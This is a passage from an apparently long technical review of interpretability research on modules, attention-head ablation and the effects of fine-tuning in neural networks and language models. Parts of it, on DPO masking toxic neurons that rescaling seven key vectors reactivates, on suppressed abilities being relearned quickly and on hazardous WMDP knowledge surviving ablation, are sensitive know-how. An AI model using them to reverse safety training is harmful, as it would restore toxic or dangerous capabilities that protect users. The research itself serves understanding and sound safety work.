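Training usually lowered this figure, but a few large weights could lower it even in a network with no meaningful organisation. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no more clustered than their shuffled copies unless training included both dropout and pruning, the permanent removal of weak connections. An earlier paper on the method, *Pruned Neural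 Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports that 5 of 10 pruned CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than every one of their shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters reflect separate computations. They trained some networks to add two side-by-side digits modulo 10, a task that allows each half of the input to be processed separately. They trained others to identify a single digit from two side-by-side examples of it. The adding networks were more clustered than the others when each network was compared with shuffled copies of itself, but not in absolute terms.

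Removing a cluster gives a more direct test of its function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared clusters with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually many clusters were important to accuracy, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. Neurons in a cluster tended to respond to similar image features, but not to the same class. Clustering can therefore suggest where to look for a module, but a cluster may have no special function.

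### Tasks with a known structure

Such methods are easier to judge when researchers know what parts a task has. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) built tasks from AND and OR gates. For one task, a correct network needed only three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second, and 16 outputs could reuse the second layer's results. But after ordinary training, wide networks spread the computation over nearly all their units.

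This kind of reuse is less demanding than the kind the double-addition test required, because the network only has to use the result of one computation in several places, not route new inputs to an existing part. Ordinary training still did not produce the compact shared part.

Patil and colleagues then removed the least important units, retrained the network, and repeated this until accuracy fell. They did the same with individual connections. The remaining networks usually matched the known structure if they had enough layers. When the task was to classify two handwritten digits at once, 33 of 36 networks split into two completely separate modules. The method did worse when parts had many inputs in common or when few outputs used a shared part.

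The networks were retrained after each removal, so these results show that pressure to use fewer parts can produce modules, but they are weaker evidence of what the original networks contained. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) also links modules to sparsity, reporting task-selective modules in a small network trained on five related tasks.

Mask tests are hard to extend to large language models because every weight needs its own adjustable number. Lepori and colleagues estimate that their search for mask settings took 2,448 GPU hours, for networks with at most about 71 million weights to mask. Removing whole attention heads takes much less compute, because a model has far fewer heads than weights.

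## Reuse and ablation of components in language models

A language model with billions of weights may have only about a thousand attention heads, so researchers can remove heads one at a time or in small groups and see which abilities the model loses. They have found heads that contribute to several tasks and heads that matter mainly for one. They have also found several ways these tests can mislead.

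### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. In the first, a text mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should predict "Matthew". In the second, a text lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour.

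The researchers used *path patching* to find the heads that contributed to each answer. They ran the model on two nearly identical texts, one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does. They then inserted one head's output from one run into the other, held the remaining heads fixed, and measured the change in the two names' scores. This isolates the head's direct effect on the answer. They then repeated the procedure for the heads that feed into that head, tracing the circuit backwards.

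In the name task, early heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* use this information to steer later *mover heads* away from "Robert", so they attend to "Matthew" and copy it to the output. In the colour task, early heads detect the second "pencil" in the same way, and mover heads copy a colour. The main difference is the middle step, where *content gatherer heads* steer the mover heads towards the right object.

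The two circuits had 32 distinct heads between them, and 25 of these were in both. The name task also needed three inhibition heads and a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The colour task instead needed three content gatherers. Circuits don't always overlap this much. A known circuit for comparing numbers in the smaller GPT-2 shares almost nothing with the name circuit. The count of shared heads also depends on how important a head must be to be included in a circuit, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

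A head could appear in both circuits but do different work in each. An experiment on the model's mistakes gives better evidence that the work is the same. GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

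The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so they had not found a way to make the model better at the task. The negative mover head unsurprisingly helped, because it directly lowers the score of a wrong colour. The inhibition heads are more informative, because changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as they do to the wrong name in the other task. The mover heads therefore respond to the same signal in both tasks, much as a subroutine accepts the same kind of input wherever a program calls it.

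Reuse makes it harder to remove the circuit for one task without affecting others. Deleting the mover heads to disable the name task, for example, would also damage the colour task. The operation of copying a selected word may be a module, but the whole task of naming the recipient of a ring probably is not.

Both tasks end with copying a word from the text, which may explain much of the overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes a similar problem in its own experiments, where two tasks with yes-or-no answers might share only the part that produces the "yes" or "no". It also cites later work in which the name circuit persisted when the prompt changed but gained extra connections. The paper cautions against assuming that reuse will either succeed or fail in a new setting.

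### One sum in many kinds of text

Arithmetic is a harder test of reuse because the same sum can appear in very different texts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, researchers found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active for 36 + 59, but also in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ended, and in some academic citations.

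One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature therefore helped produce the date and was not just active at the same time. These are selected examples, so they show that such reuse occurs but not how common it is.

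Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* is a case study of how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire thinks the model uses the same "addition module" for several tasks with this structure.

The small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to add two pairs of numbers learned addition twice, once for each pair. Sharing one adder would be more useful in a language model, because sums appear in so many forms that learning a new adder for each would be wasteful. But the model still has to recognise when a text, such as a citation, calls for addition and pick out the right numbers, and it isn't known how it does this across such varied contexts.

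Networks may also reuse an adder more readily if they start with one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and copied its weights into a larger, untrained one. They then trained the larger model on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition. It learned both operations and used the copied circuits for each. Training can evidently build on a suitable circuit that is already there, but this doesn't show that it would have produced a shared circuit by itself.

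### Arithmetic without one algorithm

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is reusable, but it is too narrow to count as an algorithm for addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of such narrow rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

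A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activation, the circuit retained 96 per cent of the model's performance by their measure. About 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough in each of the later MLP layers.

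Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as whether the first number is even.

Many imprecise rules can together pick out a precise answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer ending in 8, and a third to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. For 226 − 68, only the right answer, 158, gets all three points. Other candidates, such as 168 and 178, get at most two.

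Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one pattern from a list they had drawn up. When they removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It did not fall further because neurons for other patterns still favoured the right answer. They then removed neurons whose patterns fitted each sum. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of important neurons at random reduced it much less.

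Sums the model got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's score on the sums it got wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually rather than replacing an earlier method, as the trigonometric circuit replaced memorisation in modular addition. They already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage of training when it was good enough to study.

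How far this contradicts the trigonometric account of addition depends partly on how the two mechanisms are described. The network that added modulo 113 also combined several imprecise scores, one for each frequency. But each of those scores applied to every pair of numbers, whereas a heuristic neuron covers only some sums and often misses some that fit its pattern. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a broader mechanism.

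People chose the patterns, which might not be the natural way to divide up what the neurons do. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes adding column by column difficult. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a more conventional algorithm.

A bag of heuristics could still be a module, because a module's inner workings don't have to be elegant. But the heuristics for a single operation would probably be hard to remove cleanly, since only about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Removing the neurons for subtraction, for example, would probably damage addition, multiplication or division. The neurons for all four operations together might form a module, but the accuracy figures cover only arithmetic, so we can't tell from them what else those neurons do.

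If the reusable parts are heuristics, the view of networks as programs needs some adjustment. A model might use the same rule for last digits in sums, citations and tables without having a single subroutine for addition.

### Removing five heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of the definition of a module. In six Llama and Qwen models with 512 to 1,920 attention heads each, they looked for the five heads most important to a capability, set those heads' outputs to zero, and measured performance on that capability and several others.

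Finding five heads by trying each in turn, keeping the worst loss and starting again would take 5,120 tests in a model with 1,024 heads. Bair and colleagues instead removed many heads at once, in different random combinations, and worked out the effect of each head from the results. If $y_i$ is the accuracy in test $i$, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 when that test removed head $j$ and 0 when it did not, the method chooses the effects $x_j$ that minimise

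$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|x_j|$$

where $M$ is the number of tests and $\beta_0$ stands for the accuracy with no heads removed. The last term sets most effects to exactly zero. If only a few heads matter, 100 or 200 tests can therefore be enough. The formula also assumes that the effects of removing different heads add up, so it can underestimate two heads that back each other up.

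The table shows the average drops in percentage points, with the range across the six models. The general score is the average score on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Capability | Fall in that capability | Largest fall in general score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 23 to 61 | 1.3 |
| Writing code | 7 to 49 | 3.7 |
| Swearing | 22 to 80 | 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17 to 33 | 3.6 |

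In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the heads identified using word problems also reduced accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points, so the heads were not specific to one test. Results for some capabilities were much less stable. For example, ablation reduced swearing in the largest Qwen model by an average of 33 points, with a standard deviation of 30 across three searches.

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models are more localised. Their Qwen results don't fit this conclusion well, because scores on word problems fell by 32 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, 61 in the 7-billion one and 23 in the 14-billion one.

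The losses in general ability were small partly because the researchers excluded a few *universal heads* from the sets in the table. Many tasks depend on these heads, which are mostly in the first two layers. Removing one of them from Llama 3.1 8B reduced mathematical accuracy by 81 points, coding by 63 and the general score by 38. The model then tended to repeat itself, and it answered every problem in one coding test with a function that checks for prime numbers.

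The five heads are not self-contained either. When the researchers kept a task's heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for most of the drop in mathematics performance. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both, one attending to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing them probably keeps the numbers from reaching later neurons, while the arithmetic rules in those neurons' weights remain unchanged. If so, the two heads are more like a switch for arithmetic than the place where the model does it, and zeroing them disables the capability without erasing it.

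Hazardous knowledge was harder to isolate. Bair and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. No method they tried greatly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered scores to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, a general knowledge test in a similar format. Scores on three other tests changed little. The researchers think the head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge. A score at chance on such a test may therefore mean that the model can no longer handle the format, even though it still has the dangerous knowledge.

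### Removing heads to improve a task

Sometimes a model does better without certain attention heads. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for up to three heads whose removal would improve a model at arithmetic, coding, reading comprehension or choosing a plausible ending to a text. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each. In each model, they removed every head on its own and picked the ten most promising. They then tried removing all 175 combinations of one, two or three of those heads, and tested the best combination on new examples.

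Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was SmolLM3's in arithmetic, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. Nine of the 12 gains were below 3 percentage points, and the smallest gain in coding was 8 more correct programs out of 500. Testing on new examples makes it less likely that the search had found sets of heads that helped only by chance. However, Nguyen and colleagues have not established whether a search with different examples would choose the same heads.

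They also offer a theory of how successful training could produce a head that harms a task. In their simplified model, inputs contain features $U$, $V$ and $W$, each of which is randomly 1 or −1. Task A shows $U$ and $V$ and asks for $bV$, so the network should ignore $U$. Task B shows $U$ and $W$ and asks for $aU+cW$. The network predicts with a weighted sum, in which $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on $U$, $V$ and $W$. The average squared errors are

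$$R_A=w_0^2+(w_1-b)^2,\qquad R_B=(w_0-a)^2+(w_2-c)^2$$

The network can set $w_1=b$ and $w_2=c$, but both tasks must share one value of $w_0$. Task A needs $w_0=0$ and task B needs $w_0=a$, so training equally on both gives $w_0=a/2$. With $a=2$, each task has an error of 1.

Three attention heads can share these weights in any proportions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the heads start with very small random values, gradient descent will concentrate each feature almost entirely in one head. As in the model of the induction circuit, growth is slow at first because a head's contribution for a feature is roughly a product of trainable numbers, here four. If all four equal $\theta$, then $\theta$ grows in proportion to $\theta^3$. A head that starts at 0.1 would begin growing quickly in about a quarter of the time needed by one that starts at 0.05. By the time the slower head would reach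 that point, the faster one has removed most of the error, leaving little for the slower one to learn.

Which head gets each feature depends on the random starting values. The chance that the head with $U$ has neither $V$ nor $W$ is $(2/3)^2$, or 4/9. In that case, removing the head sets $w_0$ to 0 and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. The head was a sensible compromise between the two tasks, so with $a=2$, removing it lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

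This conflict arises only because the network is so simple. Task A's inputs never contain $W$ and task B's never contain $V$, so a network that could combine features could tell the tasks apart and use $U$ only for task B. A real language model can often identify the task from its prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues present the theory as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains they measured.

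### When later layers compensate

An ablation test is easiest to interpret if the rest of the model behaves as it did before. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that it often does not. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a player is known for. They compared each layer's *direct effect*, how much its output adds to the answer's score, with its *total effect*, how much the score changes when they replace that output with the layer's output on another prompt.

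For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may disrupt later layers. But when the researchers removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

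Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. For layers in the middle of the model, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If such a layer adds 2 points to the answer's score, removing it lowers the score by only about 0.6 points.

A later attention layer that takes over may contain a backup copy of the function, but an MLP that only subtracts less does not. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 points and an MLP then subtracts half of whatever the attention layer added, for a net gain of 1. Without the attention layer, both contributions are 0, so the model loses 1 point instead of 2, although nothing has replaced the missing computation.

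Rescaling can also look like repair. Before a transformer scores possible answers, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Suppose the stream is the pair of numbers (3, 4), which has length 5, and the right answer's score is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. If one layer supplied (1, 4), removing it leaves (2, 0), and the score becomes 1. The layer had added 1 to the first number, but removing it still raises the score because the stream becomes shorter.

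McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. Some researchers had attributed the behaviour to dropout because it trains a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent might occasionally break components during training and so favour networks that can cope, but they did not test this. Their experiments removed whole layers and covered only factual recall, so they don't show how individual heads compensate or how common the effect is elsewhere.

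Compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation is still somewhat informative. A large drop in performance shows that the model depends on a component, at least under that form of ablation, but a small drop doesn't show that the component is unimportant. Researchers may have to ablate the suspected backups at the same time. Compensation is a less serious problem for someone who only wants to disable a capability, because the accuracy measured after ablation already includes the effect of any compensation that happens without further training.

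### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Causal tracing* is a popular way to find where a language model stores a fact. Researchers add noise to the model's representation of a prompt, then restore the original activations a few at a time to see which ones bring the right answer back. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues in which causal tracing did not identify the best MLP layers for editing facts. This result casts doubt on what people sometimes assume, that the best way to change a fact is to edit the weights where the model stores it.

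This result is compatible with causal tracing being right about where the information is. Suppose an early layer adds 3 points to "Paris" as the location of a landmark. An editor could leave that layer alone and change a later one so that it adds 5 points to "Rome" for the same landmark. The edit would succeed even though the early layer still added 3 points to "Paris". An edit can therefore work at any layer that can override the original answer, even if tracing shows that activations in a different layer carry that answer in the unedited model.

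An edit of this kind suppresses the old fact without erasing it, because reversing the later change would recover "Paris". Changing the output successfully is therefore poor evidence that the old information is gone. Localisation can still help with some interventions. Merullo and colleagues used the name circuit to choose four heads to adjust in the colour task, and the adjustment worked. But they changed where the heads attended while the model was running, which is easier than rewriting a fact in the weights.

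### Concepts in pieces

Ablation also assumes that a function sits in a reasonably well-defined part of the network. Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2025 that ordinary training often produces *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several unrelated pieces, and entangled if those pieces also affect concepts that should be independent. Removing one piece would disable the concept in only some situations and also damage other concepts.

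The main experiment used small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary process, and the researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs were the same, but the evolved networks had much more orderly parts, while the trained networks built the picture from fragments with no clear relation to its structure.

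The experiment shows that two networks can behave identically but differ greatly in how easily they can be separated into parts. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a network that draws only one picture gains nothing from parts that would help it draw another, whereas a language model has to process the same names, numbers and grammar in millions of texts.

The evidence from language models is mixed. The mover heads and the feature for last digits each do the same job in different tasks, which we would not expect in a thoroughly fractured model. Arithmetic looks more fractured, since thousands of neurons each cover some sums and miss others that fit the same pattern. A direct test would be to remove one apparent piece of a concept and check whether the model fails wherever it needs that concept or only in the kind of text researchers used to find the piece.

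## What fine-tuning does to an existing capability

Fine-tuning can change every weight a little, whereas ablation disables chosen components. In small networks with known tasks, fine-tuning can suppress an ability quickly but erase it only much later.

### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with about 3 million weights on strings of letters. One of its tasks was to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, occurred in the last 40 positions. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding 1.

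They call a small change of this kind, added on top of a capability that still works, a *wrapper*. If $f$ is the old capability and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$. For a string with seven *a*s and eight *b*s, $f$ gives 7 and $g$ turns it into 8. The network seems unable to count *a*s, but removing $g$ would restore the answer 7.

To look for wrappers, the researchers searched for neurons whose removal should most improve the counting of *a*. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count *a* and made it worse at counting *b*. It is hard to see how deleting so few neurons could create a counter, although the mask experiments on untrained networks showed that selecting weights can create a function that training never produced.

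Probes gave similar results. The researchers tested them on strings without the fixed difference, so a probe could not infer the number of *a*s from the number of *b*s. In most of the fine-tuned networks, a probe could read the count of *a* about as well as in the pretrained network. Probes did worse on networks that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining and were fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate.

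Jain and colleagues also measured relearning, or *reverse fine-tuning*. Networks that had often counted *b* in pretraining recovered the ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks that had rarely counted *b* took about 3,000 steps. A control network that had learned only to count *b* in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The rare-*b* networks are the ones in which pruning revealed the wrapper. Deleting a few neurons could restore their ability to count *a*, but gradient descent needed about two-thirds as many steps to restore it as the control needed to learn it.

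In another experiment, the researchers wrote the counting program themselves and used the tool Tracr to translate it into a transformer's weights. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the network still attended to the *a*s. A higher rate changed where it attended, but only when the network couldn't use the old count as a shortcut to the right answers in the fine-tuning data.

They then tried to remove plot twists from models that write short children's stories. The results are less clear because four of the six fine-tuned models still put twists in 31 to 69 per cent of their stories. The other two did so in 12 per cent, as did a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, these two reached 56 and 44 per cent, while the control, given the same training, reached 31 per cent. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Fine-tuning had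 therefore not erased everything that helped the two models write twists, though their advantage was modest.

### Preference training and toxicity

Developers often fine-tune language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. One popular method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. Given a prompt with a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

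where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model gave it, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the original.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, that is, less inclined to produce insults and obscenities. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke such text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. To find out how, they wrote each MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

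$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the layer's nonlinearity. The *key vector* $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ is active, and the neuron then adds the *value vector* $v_i$ to the residual stream. Some value vectors raised the probability of obscene words, and subtracting just one of them from the last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

DPO hardly changed these vectors or the model's other weights. Their directions before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which made the toxic neurons less active. Lee and colleagues describe this shift as an offset that bypasses toxicity without removing it.

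Suppose a toxic neuron uses a ReLU and $k\cdot x=3$, so it adds $3v$. If the offset lowers $k\cdot x$ by 2.8, the neuron adds only $0.2v$, though neither $k$ nor $v$ has changed. Multiplying $k$ by 10 raises the contribution to $2v$. When the researchers multiplied just seven key vectors in the trained model by 10, its toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's score, and its general language quality stayed about the same.

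This shows that the toxic vectors still worked, but not that DPO had reduced toxicity mainly by suppressing them. Multiplying a key vector by 10 makes an active neuron much stronger than it was after training, but can't reactivate a neuron whose input has become negative. In the example, an offset of −4 would leave the neuron at zero whatever the multiplier.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested the explanation more directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took four models from before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their post-DPO activation levels. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24 per cent in GPT-2 Medium, 17 per cent in Mistral 7B and about 3 per cent or less in the Llama and Gemma models.

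The rest came from small changes spread over all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them moved the residual stream away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the total effect was a modest difference between two large sums. Setting only the first group to their post-DPO levels reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in two models and almost as much in the other two. The researchers had chosen these neurons because they changed in the right direction, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

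The correction does not change the main conclusion that DPO did not delete the toxic vectors, but it does change the explanation of what masks them. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO spreads a thin mask over the whole network, which small disruptions anywhere might break. They did not measure how small a disruption would be enough. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also describes toxicity as distributed across layers.

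Other work shows that preference training doesn't need to build much that is new. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that could only turn a model's existing sparse features up or down. It did well on the preference objective and relied more on features for style and formatting than on features for concepts such as honesty, though ordinary preference training might work differently. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding one nearly fixed direction to the model's final activations. If this approximation is good, subtracting that direction should undo much of the training.

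The wrappers in the counting network were concentrated in a few neurons, whereas DPO's changes were small and widely spread. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because DPO penalises departures from the original model, which discourages large changes in any one place. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

None of these experiments shows what happens if fine-tuning continues long after the behaviour has disappeared. Luo and colleagues tracked the behaviour and the representations behind it for up to 10 million steps, using an artificial grammar whose structure they knew completely.

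The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces every symbol with a pair, repeating this for four levels to produce 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible pairs and no two symbols shared a pair, so each sequence had only one derivation. The grammar could produce about 11 trillion sequences. A transformer with 12.6 million weights trained on about 128 million of them, so it could not have succeeded by memorising every possible sequence.

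The researchers then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the network on sequences from the smaller grammar. The deleted rules never appeared in the new data, which contained no new rules and no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones.

The *generation probe* measures what the network produces. The researchers had the network generate sequences, identified the rules used in each one, and calculated what share were deleted rules. At every level, this share fell quickly from about half to nearly zero.

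The *representation probe* measures whether the network still recognises the deleted rules when they occur in its input. Suppose symbol X can become the pair (3, 17), by a kept rule, or (9, 4), by a deleted one. The researchers replaced (3, 17) with (9, 4) in an otherwise suitable sequence. Since both pairs stand for X, the right prediction for the end of the sequence is the same, and a network that still knows this should have nearly the same activations. They calculated

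$$q=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\right]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two sequences, $\hat h$ is the standardised list of $d$ activations just before the network predicts the last token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pairs. If the swap makes no difference, $q$ is 1. It stayed close to 1 long after the deleted rules had vanished from the output, and started to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

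The network also still used this information. When the earlier part of a sequence contained deleted rules but its ending followed kept ones, the network predicted the ending almost as well as possible. This ability declined at about the same time as $q$. So for a long stretch of training, the network could interpret rules that it no longer used to generate sequences.

A second probe, this one linear, confirmed the result. The researchers trained it to identify symbols using only sequences produced by kept rules, then tested it on sequences produced by deleted rules. It could succeed only if the network represented a symbol the same way whichever rule had produced it.

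### Why the two processes run at different speeds

Suppression began at the level closest to the tokens, level 1, and reached level 4 last. The time it took at level $\ell$ grew roughly as

$$m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$$

where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With three rules kept, this is about 1.7 for level 1 and 9 for level 4, so level 4 takes about 5.2 times as long.

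Luo and colleagues explain this by how much the deletion changes the probability of the next token. At level 1, a token typically has six possible partners, each with a probability of 1/6. After the deletion, three have a probability of 1/3 and three have none, so every probability has changed by 1/6. A symbol higher up can lead to the same token through many chains of rules, and some of the changes cancel out. The typical size of the change is then about

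$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell}}-\frac{1}{m^{\ell}}\right)}$$

for $v$ symbols and $m$ original rules. A smaller change gives gradient descent a weaker signal, so suppression takes longer.

The explanation is incomplete. The simple formula follows from this expression only when $m_{\text{keep}}$ is much smaller than $m$. With three of six rules kept, the full expression makes level 4 about 3.8 times as slow as level 1, not 5.2. The argument also assumes that the features stay fixed and the network only learns a new way to read them out. When the researchers forced a network to behave approximately this way, level 1 fell at the predicted time, but the higher levels took longer than in the real network. The argument therefore doesn't fully explain why the formula fits the measurements at those levels.

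Even so, level affects suppression much less than it affects learning. In pretraining, the number of examples needed for levels 2 to 4 grew as $m^{\ell+1}$, so with six rules ($m = 6$) level 4 needed 36 times as many as level 2. In fine-tuning with three rules kept, level 4 took only three times as long as level 2. The researchers think this is because fine-tuning can use the hierarchy the network has already learned.

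The slow loss of representations followed a different pattern. It began at about the same time at all three levels tested, and changes to the training affected it differently.

| Change to fine-tuning | Suppression of deleted rules | Loss of their representations |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | Takes 2 times as long | Takes 4 times as long |
| Stop pushing down tokens that are already very improbable | Levels off just above zero | Unchanged |
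| Add weight decay | Same speed | Sooner, if the decay is strong enough |
| Pull weights towards their pretrained values | Same speed | Later, or not at all during the run |

The learning rate's effect on the speed of each process shows what drives that process. The researchers trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that makes each weight's step roughly the size of the learning rate $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. If the steps all go in one direction, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the weight moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a distance $\delta$ therefore takes about $\delta/\eta$ steps in the first case and $(\delta/\eta)^2$ in the second.

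With a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps in the same direction or 10,000 in random directions. At half that rate, it takes 200 or 40,000. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates over a tenfold range. The time taken to suppress the behaviour varied as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time taken to lose the representations varied as $1/\eta^2$. So a steady signal from the data seems to suppress the behaviour, while random variation between batches seems to slowly degrade the representations.

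Continued suppression might have damaged the representations instead. To check, the researchers changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token once it was about 3,000 times less probable than the top token. The network then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but it lost their representations on the same schedule as before.

Weight decay, which helped remove the memorised solution in grokking, makes this loss happen noticeably sooner only if it acts faster than random drift. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, it takes roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to act, or 100,000 steps for $\eta=0.0001$ and $\lambda=0.1$. A pull towards the pretrained weights delays the loss. When the pull was strong enough, the linear probe remained almost perfectly accurate for the whole run, although the network stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly. A developer could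 therefore add this pull to preserve an ability while fine-tuning hides it, but it would work against erasing the ability.

### How long relearning takes

Luo and colleagues also took networks from different points in fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 per cent of the rules used at a given level, close to the original 50 per cent, and compared this with the number of steps a network starting from random weights needed.

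| Level | After suppression, before representational loss | After representational loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Much faster than from scratch | Still faster than from scratch |
| 2 and 3 | Faster than from scratch | Slower than from scratch |
| 1 | Slower than from scratch | Slower than from scratch |

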